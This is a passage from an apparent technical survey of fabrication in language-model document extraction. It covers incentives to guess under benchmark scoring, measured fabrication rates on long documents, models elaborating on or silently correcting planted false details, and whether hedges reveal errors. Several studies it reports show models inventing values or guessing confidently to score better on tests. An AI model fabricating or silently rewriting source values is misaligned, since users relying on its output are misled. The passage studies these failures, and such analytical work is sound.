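which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three). Guessing Renshaw would then have an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6, while an answer with an 80% chance of being right would still be worth 0.2.

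The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher, as OpenAI's own figures show. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong without web access. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would have scored −51 per 100 questions, against −4 for the GPT-5 model.

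The argument applies only partly to extraction, because null can be the right answer. If there is a 70% chance that a notice names no judge, null has an expected score of 0.7 under a rule that credits correct nulls, and any name has an expected score of at most 0.3. Guessing improves the expected score when the document probably contains the value but the model cannot read or find it. It also does so on tests without empty fields, such as *LLMStructBench*. The argument can explain why models supply names where the document plainly gives none only if we assume that they learn to guess on general tests and continue to do so in extraction.

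That assumption is plausible but hard to verify. Kalai and colleagues support their claim with a mathematical argument and a survey of benchmarks, but did not test it by training the same model under two scoring rules. The drop from o3 to GPT-5 fits their account, but the two models differ in more than this reward. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious and leaves out hedged or partial answers.

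Kalai and colleagues argue that even when a model has a document to consult, the incentive to guess remains whenever a search fails to turn up a confident answer.

### Fabrication in long documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the largest measurement of fabrication by models that are given documents. It covers 35 models with downloadable weights and used 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them input. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, and another company lent most of the servers.

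Its method, called RIKER, starts with a database of invented entities and facts. Software uses templates, not a language model, to turn the database into documents, and generates questions from the same data. Every correct answer is therefore known in advance, and no model can have seen the documents in training. Some questions ask for a fact in a single document, and others require combining several documents, for example to count or add. Two kinds of question test for fabrication. One asks about entities that appear nowhere in the documents, and the other about an optional field that a particular document leaves out.

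The second kind closely resembles the judge field in the Leeds notice, but Roig publishes only a combined rate for both kinds. The rate covers any specific answer to these questions, so it also includes details that a model took from a different entity. Those would be misplaced values under the definitions used for extraction.

Roig tested the models on document collections of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. The smallest is roughly 24,000 English words. The table lists six of the models, each at its most favourable settings.

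| Model | Single-document facts found at 32K (%) | Fabrication at 32K (%) | Fabrication at 128K (%) | Fabrication at 200K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.72 | 1.19 | 3.19 | Not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.47 | 3.37 | 12.43 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.64 | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.84 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.73 | 28.08 | 38.82 | 43.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.18 | 49.50 | 56.67 | Not tested |

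At 32,000 tokens, the lowest rate was 1.19%, the median was about 25%, and only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%. At 128,000 tokens, five of 26 models were below 10%, and at 200,000 tokens none were. However, only 11 models were tested at 200,000 tokens, and they did not include the five with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens, so other models might still stay below 10% at that length.

Fabrication increased with input length for most models, but the size of the increase varied widely. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% to 70%, while Qwen3 Next's rose by only about three percentage points. A few weak models fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, although most of them also became worse at finding facts. Roig does not isolate the cause of the increase. Longer collections may contain more entities that resemble each other, so a model can attribute one entity's details to another, or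 the model may find it harder to establish that something is absent. Either way, results on short documents are weak evidence of how a model will handle a 300-page file.

The study also shows that finding facts in a document and avoiding fabrication are different abilities. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both scored just above 90% at finding facts that the documents contained, but their error rates on the fabrication questions were 3% and 50%, respectively. The two abilities are partly related, since many of the weakest models did badly on both. But a company that tests models only on completed forms could choose Llama 3.1 70B and discover later that it often fabricates answers when forms have blanks.

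Model size did not explain the difference. Llama 3.1 had fabrication rates of 40%, 50% and 27% in its versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Rates varied more between model families, which Roig takes as a sign that resistance to fabrication comes from training. This variation also complicates the incentive argument, because the developers of all these models compete on similar public benchmarks, yet the best-case rates ranged from about 1% to 78%. Other choices in training must therefore matter a great deal.

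Roig also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, and many developers use this setting for factual answers. A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. But a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of the combinations, and Roig concludes that a temperature of zero can increase fabrication.

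That conclusion is doubtful, because the "higher" group contains three settings (0.4, 0.7 and 1.0), and one of them would be best about 75% of the time if temperature made no difference. A temperature of 0 was actually best more often than chance would predict. The differences between settings were also mostly small, so the choice of model matters far more than the temperature.

Temperature had a clearer effect on endless repetition. At zero, some models repeated text on long inputs until they hit the output limit. This happened in 14% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens, compared with 2% at a temperature of 1. In extraction, such repetition would usually produce broken JSON, which software can detect, whereas an invented name passes unnoticed.

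Roig's figures cover models available around the end of 2025, but not the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All the documents were in English, and Roig notes that no one has yet reproduced the results with a different method.

### When models choose "no relation"

In *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models*, Aguda, Wilson and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase (2025) found what looks like the opposite tendency. They studied relation extraction, in which a model reads a passage and states how two named things are connected. The model chooses from a list of relations that includes "no relation". In one example, it reasoned that "shareholder of" was the right description, saw that the list lacked it, and chose "no relation". The researchers call this conservative bias and conclude that it occurs twice as often as hallucination.

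Their data support a weaker claim. They tested GPT-4 and two smaller models at two temperatures on two datasets, one of financial reports and one of news and web text. In the main test, where the models had to choose from the list, the conservative rate was higher than the hallucination rate in seven of the 12 combinations and lower in five. With GPT-4 on the news and web text, hallucinations were about twice as common as conservative answers.

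The two rates also have different denominators. The hallucination rate is a share of all items, while the conservative rate is a share of only the items where the model chose "no relation" as the least wrong option. Aguda and colleagues publish the size of that group, so one can convert the conservative rate into a share of all items. If we take their definitions at face value, conservative answers then outnumber hallucinations in only three of the 12 combinations. They still do for GPT-4 on the financial reports, where about 0.7% of items get conservative answers and 0.04% get hallucinations.

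Whether these answers are errors is also debatable. The study used only items that human annotators had labelled "no relation" or "other". In the shareholder example, "no relation" matches the reference answer, and the information is missing because of a gap in the list. An omission in document extraction is different because the schema has a field for the value and the text contains it.

Differences between the tasks could explain why GPT-4 rarely invented relations in the financial reports while many of Roig's models often invented facts. A relation extractor usually has only a short passage to search before concluding that a relation is absent, and it picks its answer from a short list that includes "no relation". In contrast, a field for a judge's name accepts any text, and the model can produce a huge number of plausible names.

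Aguda and colleagues also removed the list and asked GPT-4 to describe the relation in its own words. It then proposed a relation for about 80% of the same kind of items. Many of these descriptions may be correct, since "no relation" in the reference can mean only that none of the listed relations applies. But the change shows that the available answers strongly affect whether a model supplies one. A restrictive format can discourage unsupported answers if it includes a clear way to indicate that nothing fits, but a schema that requires a judge's name and forbids null does not.

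## What happens when the text contains false or altered details

A document can also contain a wrong value because a clerk mistyped it, a scanner misread it or someone changed it. Researchers study this by planting a false detail in a text and comparing a model's output with both the altered and the original version. The model may copy the false detail, add invented details to it, or silently replace it with a value that its training makes more likely. Medical studies tend to treat copying as a failure, but it is the correct response when the task is extraction.

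### Three responses to an altered notice

Suppose someone changes "Leeds" in the hearing notice to "Ledsworth", a town that does not exist, and the law firm's schema also has a field for the county.

| Response | City | County | Compared with the altered notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the false detail | Ledsworth | null | Both fields are correct |
| Elaborates on it | Ledsworth | West Yorkshire | The county is a fabricated detail |
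| Silently replaces it | Leeds | null | The city is a fabricated detail |

A model that returns "Ledsworth" has faithfully extracted a false detail from the altered notice. The firm now has the wrong city in its records, but anyone who checks the notice can see where the error came from. The true location is "Leeds", but the altered notice does not support that answer, and returning it would hide the error in the notice.

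Dates can be harder to judge. If someone changes the year of the hearing, a notice issued on 2 April 2026 might announce a hearing on 14 May 2025. Most readers would guess that the tribunal meant 2026, but the year of issue could be the mistake, so the notice does not establish that the hearing is in 2026. The faithful value is 2025-05-14, ideally with a warning that the two dates conflict. Many schemas have no field for such a warning, so the model must either copy the date or correct it.

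*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes separate codes for flagging an error, fixing it silently and accommodating it, which means reorganizing the analysis so that the false value appears to make sense. In a pilot of six conversations with the free version of ChatGPT, Lavinda planted five errors in chemistry laboratory results. ChatGPT identified three in its first replies and the other two after the user mentioned that a teaching assistant suspected a problem. In one of those two cases, it identified the scale of the experiment as wrong but kept a conclusion that depended on that scale. The pilot is too small to estimate a rate, but it shows that a model can identify an error without correcting the conclusions that depend on it.

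### Elaborating on a planted medical detail

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to made-up medical details. They prepared 300 simulated patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Physicians validated the cases, which came in short and long versions with the same medical content. The team ran six models with default settings, with a cautionary prompt, and at a temperature of zero, producing 5,400 outputs.

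The models often gave convincing explanations of things that do not exist. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples. One chatbot described the invented "Casper-Lew Syndrome" as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches. "Helkand Disease", also invented, was described as a genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

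Without the cautionary prompt, the rate ranged from 50% to about 82%, depending on the model. The prompt lowered the average across all models from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from the researchers' institution, describes the prompt as a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. One of the researchers says there that the reminder cut errors "nearly in half", though the average fell by only a third. Setting the temperature to zero did not significantly improve the results, and short cases produced slightly more errors than long ones.

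These percentages don't measure extraction errors. Omar and colleagues counted a hallucination when a model elaborated on the planted detail, while Mount Sinai's account also treats repeating it as a fault. An extraction model that enters "Casper-Lew Syndrome" in a diagnosis field has extracted the detail correctly. It fabricates only if it also enters a symptom, such as neck stiffness, that the record doesn't mention. The study's task also invited explanation, whereas a schema with a single diagnosis field leaves little room for it. A schema that also asks for the cause and typical symptoms would leave more, so the risk of elaboration probably depends a good deal on which other fields the schema includes.

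### Later tests of planted details

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. In February 2026, the same group published a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researchers added one false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes, and also tested health myths from Reddit and short cases written by physicians. One altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary advice. Mount Sinai mentions nine models and more than a million prompts, while a University of Nebraska Medical Center summary gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

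According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), false details in discharge notes misled the models more often than false claims in social media posts. Extraction mostly involves texts with an official style, such as court notices, invoices and medical records, so models are less likely to question false statements in them. Models are therefore more likely to copy a false detail, which keeps the output faithful to the text, but users should not count on a warning.

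*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) comes closer to repeating the 2025 test. In May and June 2026, the researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, 100 orthodontic questions. Forty-five of the questions contained an invented detail, such as a bracket system or a treatment protocol. The models gave false information that the researchers thought could change a patient's treatment in 60 of the 225 answers to those questions (27%), compared with 5 of the 275 answers to the other questions (2%). Part of this difference comes from the study's design, because the category that covers most of these errors applied only to questions with an invented detail.

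The rates were similar whether the invention was the subject of the question (29%) or an incidental detail in a realistic one (25%). However, the models had no document to read, and all five were released before 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how the newest models handle an altered file.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), by contrast, found that models rarely agreed with a false premise in a question. It tested five models at many context lengths and in several formats. The highest rate of agreement for any combination was 8.3% (5 of 60 answers), and most rates were at or below 3%. The same experiment recorded no invented answers to 5,760 questions about facts that the text never stated, whereas Roig measured much higher rates.

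The difference from the medical results may be partly due to where the false statement appears. A model can check a false premise in a question against the document. If the false statement is in the document, the model can check it only against what it learned in training or other parts of the document. A low rate of agreement with false premises in questions is therefore weak evidence that a model would detect an altered notice.

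### When models restore the original fact

Silent replacement is the least visible of the three responses because the output looks right. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A teacher asks a model to summarize the student's work, and the model changes the description to a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, so the teacher never learns of the mistake. Li and colleagues call output that is true but unfaithful to the source "harmful factuality".

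They measured it with 1,000 Wikipedia passages in which annotators had marked the names of people, places and other things. They altered these names in two ways. The "soft" method uses BERT, an older language model that represents a word as a vector v. It adds random noise to the vector,

v̂ = v + α · δ

where δ is the noise and α sets its strength. Software then picks the word in BERT's vocabulary whose vector points in the direction closest to v̂. With a small α, "Einstein" might become "Bohr". In the "hard" method, GPT-4o proposes a replacement of the same type and similar length that is not a synonym, such as "Isaac Newton" for "Albert Einstein".

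Eight models then summarized the altered passages, rephrased them and answered questions about them. Software searched the summaries and rephrasings for the original and altered versions of each name. It recorded harmful factuality if only the original name appeared. The other possible outcomes were the altered name alone, both names or neither.

In summaries, models restored between 1.5% and 7.7% of the altered names. These rates look low mainly because summaries leave out most names. With the soft method, GPT-4o's summaries included neither the original nor the altered form of 83% of the altered names. An extraction model cannot skip a name so easily, because it has a field to fill. The share of restorations among the names that a summary mentions is therefore more informative, and readers can calculate it from the published results.

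| Model | Soft method: all altered names (%) | Soft method: names mentioned (%) | Hard method: all altered names (%) | Hard method: names mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.65 | 41 | 3.54 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.88 | 33 | 2.53 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 5.35 | 32 | 2.11 | 10 |
| o1 | 3.88 | 25 | 1.91 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.81 | 19 | 1.51 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.78 | 20 | 1.86 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.84 | 13 | 1.51 | 6 |
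| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.88 | 6 | 1.52 | 5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models make more unwanted corrections, probably because they know more facts. The soft results mostly fit this. GPT-4o had a much higher rate than GPT-4o mini, as did the 8-billion-parameter Llama compared with the smallest Llama. The hard results show smaller differences. Li and colleagues also describe reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as more robust. That is hard to reconcile with the results for o4-mini, a reasoning model that had the highest rate under both methods.

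The soft method probably gives higher rates because its replacements are less natural. It can replace a name of several words with a single word, which makes the alteration easier to notice. A typical slip in an office document, such as one plausible city in place of another, is more like the hard method's replacements. When GPT-4o rephrased passages altered by the hard method, it restored only about 4% of the names it mentioned.

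GPT-4o restored altered names more often when they came early in a passage, but the effect of position was small when it rephrased the whole passage. With the soft method, its summaries restored 11.8% of altered names in the first quarter of a passage, 2.4% in the middle half and 1.0% in the last quarter. These rates differ so much partly because the summaries drew mostly on the beginning. Among the names they mentioned, the rates were 41%, 31% and 21%. In rephrasing, the rates were 18%, 17% and 14% of all altered names. A user therefore has little reason to assume that a late field is safe from correction.

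Models may have made some restorations by copying the original name from elsewhere in the passage rather than recalling it from memory. A name often occurs several times, and the paper is unclear about whether the researchers altered every occurrence or only the first. Li and colleagues checked for copying by excluding repeated names from one set of GPT-4o results. They found that the overall trends held, but the rate fell from 4.4% to 1.7% for names near the beginning and from 11% to 7% for names mentioned in the summaries.

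Of the tests Li and colleagues ran, the multiple-choice test is the most like filling in a field. The model read an altered passage and a question, then chose between the original name and the altered one. The test included only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. With the hard method, GPT-4.1 chose the original name about 36% of the time, GPT-4o 33% and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 17%. This format may exaggerate the problem, because it shows the model the original name, which an extraction prompt does not.

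All of these tests used Wikipedia, so the models had probably learned the facts in training. A model can't have learned where a tribunal will hear Helen Marsh's appeal, so it has less basis for restoring "Leeds". Models are more likely to correct public facts, such as a company's headquarters or a drug's standard dose, and details for which the rest of the document suggests a different value.

### Three proposed mechanisms

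To explain the corrections, Li and colleagues examined outputs that contained both the false and the true name. They identified three patterns:

- **Error correction.** The model contrasts the two names. Given a passage that calls Kilimanjaro the highest mountain in the world, it writes that the highest mountain is Everest, not Kilimanjaro.
- **Confusion of names.** The model treats two names for one thing as separate things, or mixes up two things with the same name. For example, it writes about IBM and International Business Machines as if they were different companies.
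- **Conflation.** The model merges separate facts into a new one. From a film starring Leonardo DiCaprio and an award for Brad Pitt, it creates an award-winning film starring both.

GPT-4.1 then scored a sample of outputs from 0 to 5 on how strongly each pattern appeared. In its own summaries of softly altered passages, error correction scored 2.1 and the other two patterns about 1.1 each. With the hard method, error correction and conflation were both common, but confusion of names almost disappeared, scoring below 0.4 for every model.

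These patterns describe the text that models wrote, and the study did not examine the internal process that produced it. They also come from the rare outputs that mention both names, which made up at most 4.2% of cases in any summary or rephrasing test. When an output contains only "Everest", a reader cannot tell whether the model recognized an error or wrote the more familiar name. Extraction usually has this problem because a field has room for only one value.

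### Instructions that reduce corrections

Li and colleagues added an instruction to "only use the context and knowledge in the given text" and not the model's own knowledge. This roughly halved the rate of corrections in summaries for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. GPT-4.1's rate fell from over 5% of all softly altered names to under 2.5%.

That instruction has the opposite aim to the reminder that Omar and colleagues used, which encourages a model to treat the text as possibly wrong. Their approach suits a doctor who wants advice, but in extraction it could lead a model to replace a strange value instead of copying it. Neither study measured whether reducing one fault increases the other. A sensible extraction prompt might ask the model to copy each value exactly and flag possible errors in a separate field, but these experiments did not test that combination.

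*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) found a similar benefit from instructions in models that transcribe images of documents and tend to correct misspelled words. Telling two small models not to correct anything reduced the additional errors caused by altered words by roughly 30% to 50%. But for one of the models, the share of wrong words in unaltered documents rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. If few documents contain mistakes, such an instruction could add more errors than it prevents.

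### Confidence in a false answer

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) found in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* that a false statement in the text often makes a model more certain, so a detector can't rely on uncertainty as a warning. They took 3,000 questions from two public datasets that provide a supporting passage for each question, and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages to include plausible errors. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the correct one and 15 times with the false one.

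When given false passages, the models answered most questions wrong almost every time, including many that they usually answered correctly without help.

To measure uncertainty, Zhou and colleagues used the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. If a₁ to a_K are the K highest scores, the uncertainty is

EU = K / ((a₁ + 1) + (a₂ + 1) + … + (a_K + 1))

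Higher scores count as more evidence and lower the uncertainty. The paper illustrates this by asking the Qwen2.5 model who the president of the United States is. One version of the prompt has no added text, another includes a neutral sentence, and a third falsely states that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election. The paper lists five token scores for each version, and these are enough to calculate the uncertainty and the probability of the first token if all other tokens are ignored.

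| Added text | Leading first token | Score | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Joe | 30.62 | 0.045 | 98% |
| Neutral sentence | I | 23.25 | 0.051 | 87% |
| False statement | Ol | 45.28 | 0.033 | Over 99.99% |

The false statement made the model more confident in "Oliver" than it had been in "Joe Biden", the answer that was correct when its training ended.

The main experiment showed the same tendency in questions that a model usually got right without a passage and usually got wrong with a false one. For all three models, the uncertainty scores became more concentrated at low values, most clearly for Google's Gemma 3. The analysis used only the most certain tokens in each answer, so it does not show that the model was confident about every part of a wrong answer. The uncertainty score also falls if all the raw scores rise by the same amount, even though the probabilities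 stay the same. In the presidential example, the probabilities agree with the uncertainty scores, but the paper does not report probabilities for the main experiment.

Fabricated evidence can lead models to commit to an answer almost as often as real evidence does. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested 12 models on 24 events whose outcomes they could not know. The models committed to an answer in 37.6% of cases with real evidence, 36.8% with entirely fabricated evidence and 24.5% with none. For three Claude models, the rate was 40.3% with either kind of evidence and 1.4% without any.

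High confidence in a copied value is reasonable in extraction because the text contains that value. If the altered notice gives the city as "Ledsworth", a good model should assign that name a high probability. A confidence-based detector will then accept the name, and so will a check against the notice. Only a contradiction within the document or an outside record, such as the tribunal's list, can show that the city is wrong.

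Repeating the extraction is unlikely to help either, since the model reads the same false statement each time. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, point out that systematic errors can be confident and repeatable. Their detector removes the most influential keyword from a question and checks how the answer changes. It reached an AUROC of up to 0.91 on questions about scientists when the model had the necessary knowledge.

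A similar test might expose silent replacements. If software deletes the sentence about the city and repeats the extraction, a model that copied "Ledsworth" from it should return null, while a model that supplied "Leeds" from elsewhere might return it again. Tong and colleagues worked with misleading questions, not altered documents, so this use of their idea is speculative. The test could show that a value came from outside the sentence, but not whether the sentence was true.

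## Whether hedging and other wording give a fabrication away

Hedges such as "possibly" and "I think" are somewhat more common in models' wrong answers than in their right ones. Flagging answers that contain hedges would be the simplest way to detect fabrications, because software could do it without running a second model or opening the document. But most wrong answers contain no hedges, and the usual output format of an extraction system leaves no place for them.

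A hedge can enter an extraction task in three ways. The model may add one unprompted, writing that the judge is "possibly David Renshaw". It may add one because it was instructed to mark uncertain answers. Or the document may already contain one. If the tribunal writes to Helen Marsh that it will hold a second hearing "possibly in March", the doubt is the tribunal's, not the model's, and a faithful extraction has to keep the "possibly".

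A bare JSON value cannot hold these hedges. A date field accepts "2027-03-01" but not "possibly in March", and a field with fixed options also rejects hedges. A text field would accept "possibly David Renshaw", but a program that looks up judges by name would fail to find him, so a developer has good reason to ask for the name alone. Constrained decoding also blocks any remark the model might add before or after the data. A schema needs a separate field to keep a hedge.

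### How researchers identify hedges

Some researchers measure hedging with word lists. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts hedges with a list of 12 entries, including "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", and uses a second list for boosters such as "definitely". The software matches whole words, so it does not find "may" inside "maybe". It also skips a match if "not" or a similar word appears in the three tokens before it, so "not clearly" does not count as a booster. Such lists are easy to reproduce, but they miss unlisted wording, such as "I think" in this case.

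Language models can also pick out hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to do this and checked 300 samples by hand, finding 97% precision and 100% recall.

A third option is to score how confident a whole sentence sounds. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, paid online workers to score sentences from 0 to 100, then trained a small model to predict the average. The model's typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. However, Tao and colleagues had discarded scores far from the average for each level of confidence, which left 12,762 of 50,000. The test therefore covers only sentences on which several readers roughly agreed.

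Hedging rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies classify the same wording differently. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* counts "likely" as a hedge, while Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put it in a middle category with plain statements. One medical study codes "difficult to assess" as uncertainty about a diagnosis, and another removes it because it describes the quality of the image.

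### When a hedge in the document disappears

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) studied how models treat doubts that doctors express in medical records. They sorted the doctors' wording into five levels.

| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Certain absent | The patient does not have the condition | "no evidence of", "ruled out" |
| Probable | The condition is more likely present than absent | "likely", "suspicious for" |
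| Possible | The condition is one reasonable possibility | "possible", "cannot exclude" |
| Indeterminate | The information does not settle the matter | "unclear", "difficult to assess" |
| Non-asserted | Someone still has to check for the condition | "rule out", "?" |

A small change in wording can change the level of certainty. "Pneumonia ruled out" means that the patient does not have pneumonia, while "rule out pneumonia" is an instruction to check for it.

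Du and colleagues used rule-based software to find 9,184 phrases expressing uncertainty, each linked to a condition, in 1,200 documents. They avoided language models at this stage so that the same kind of system would not both produce the labels and be tested against them. Three models then wrote handover summaries for clinicians and plain-language versions for patients. Without special instructions, the models preserved the original level of uncertainty less than half the time and turned roughly two in five phrases into definite statements. Telling them to preserve uncertainty did not fully prevent this. Some of the measured loss may come from incorrect labels, since two reviewers judged only 82% of a sample to be correct.

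*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortened transcripts of Japanese videos tended to lose conversational hedges, while formal ones were kept more often. If that applies more widely, the hedge in a witness's "I reckon it was March" is more likely to be lost than the one in a court's "provisionally listed for March".

These studies measured rewriting, but extraction is even more likely to drop hedges because each field has so little space. If the tribunal's letter says "possibly in March" and the hearing date field contains only "March", the value is a fabricated detail because the letter neither states nor entails that the hearing will be in March. A search for "March" in the letter would still find a match.

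A schema can prevent this by pairing each value with a field for the document's own hedge. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) similarly gave Gemini 2.5 Flash each finding from X-ray reports, along with its sentence, and asked for only the words that expressed uncertainty about that finding. The run cost about a dollar. The model sometimes returned words about severity, measurement or onset instead, so the results needed cleaning. This is also the study that removed "difficult to assess" in 11 cases.

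Another design would have the model choose from a fixed list of certainty levels, but one study gives some reason for caution. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) showed nine models sets of simulated predictions and asked them to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The models usually chose the same phrase when the input was the same, but stronger phrases did not reliably go with higher numbers, particularly for certainty. Giving the models the exact statistics did not solve the problem. This evidence is indirect, because the models were turning numbers into words, not sorting a document's hedges. Still, copying the words "possibly in March" avoids the choice, and anyone can check the copy against the letter.

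### How often wrong answers contain a hedge

Sadi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on unprompted hedges. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before scoring any answers. They asked five open-weight models 142 short factual questions: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. Each question had a full version and a version that left out the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

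The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest with an error rate of 52.0%, compared with 39.1% for the full questions.

Two raters coded the wording of each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally", or a plain statement) or assertive ("definitely"). The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Nearly all the other wrong answers were qualified. Using the three codes to separate wrong answers from right ones gave an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance.

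The models' wording was not much more cautious when a question lacked a referent, which is discouraging for extraction from incomplete documents. They hedged 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to full ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions named the referent the model had assumed or pointed out that something was missing.

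The labels needed two rounds of correction. The raters' agreement on wording was at first only moderate, with a kappa of 0.498 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it reached 1.0 after they reread the definitions and rescored the answers. An audit then found that both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues reviewed 468 replies with help from an AI system and relabelled 247 of them as abstentions, leaving about 520 wrong answers. Counting requests for clarification as wrong answers could make hedges look like a better warning than they are, because a reply such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" sounds uncertain.

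The 75.3% also depends on how the answers were coded. The qualified category includes weak hedges such as "likely", so a broader definition would give a lower figure. The prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The models answered from memory, without a document, so the study does not measure how often they would hedge an invented judge or date.

### What the same rates would mean for extraction

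Suppose that the rates did carry over to a system that lets models hedge and that fabricates 5% of its values. The likelihood ratio of a hedge is its frequency among wrong answers divided by its frequency among right ones:

24.7% / 11.1% ≈ 2.2

The ratio for a missing hedge is 75.3% / 88.9%, or about 0.85. Multiplying the initial odds of fabrication by the relevant ratio gives the new odds. An initial probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. A hedge raises the odds to about 0.117, a probability of about 10%. A missing hedge lowers the probability only to about 4%.

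The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 extracted values, 50 of them fabricated.

| | Fabricated | Correct | Share fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hedge | 12 | 105 | about 10% |
| Without a hedge | 38 | 845 | about 4% |

A reviewer who checked every hedged value would look at 117 values, find 12 fabrications and miss 38. Hedges look more useful in Sadi and colleagues' test mainly because about 44% of all answers there were wrong. The error rate was 64.0% for hedged answers and 40.2% for the others. If the output format removes hedges, the absence of a hedge doesn't change the probability that a value is fabricated, which stays at 5%.

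### Errors that remain when a model may say "I don't know"

A prompt can allow a model to express uncertainty, and Kim and colleagues tested how this changes the errors. They put short factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B without any documents. They then repeated each question in different words, with different instructions and with different settings for randomness. They sorted the questions that a model had first got wrong into three groups:

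- **Semantic illusion.** At least one repeat produces the right answer. The name comes from research on people who say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the story is about Noah.
- **Expressed uncertainty.** No repeat produces the right answer, but at least one contains a hedge or "I don't know".
- **Confabulation.** Every repeat is wrong and none expresses uncertainty.

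| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty | Confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 2% | 36% |
| Also allow "I don't know" | 64% | 32% | 4% |

Allowing "I don't know" thus moved most confabulations into the group where the model expressed uncertainty. A single "I don't know" among dozens of repeats is enough to move a question, so the change is smaller than it looks, and a user who runs the prompt once would see fewer admissions. The share of semantic illusions could not fall in this test, because a right answer in any repeat takes precedence over a hedge in another.

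Kim and colleagues also examined seven detectors that rely on some form of uncertainty. On average, these missed 34% of confabulations under the answer-only instructions and 50% of the few that remained when "I don't know" was allowed, although results varied widely between detectors. Detectors that used the wording were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations. This is largely true by definition, because a confabulation contains no hedge. Detectors that used the model's internal activity did better on confabulations.

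In extraction, the closest equivalent to allowing "I don't know" is a field that accepts null, with an instruction to use it when the text gives no value. If models respond to this as they do to being allowed to say "I don't know", it will remove many of the values that a hedge might have marked. The remaining fabrications will tend to show no sign of doubt, so wording will become less useful for detecting them even as extraction improves.

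### Hedges on request

Tao and colleagues compared the hedges models use unprompted with those they use when asked to hedge. They tested ten models on SimpleQA and used the small model described earlier to convert each answer's wording into a confidence score. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Unprompted | Requested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 |
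| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
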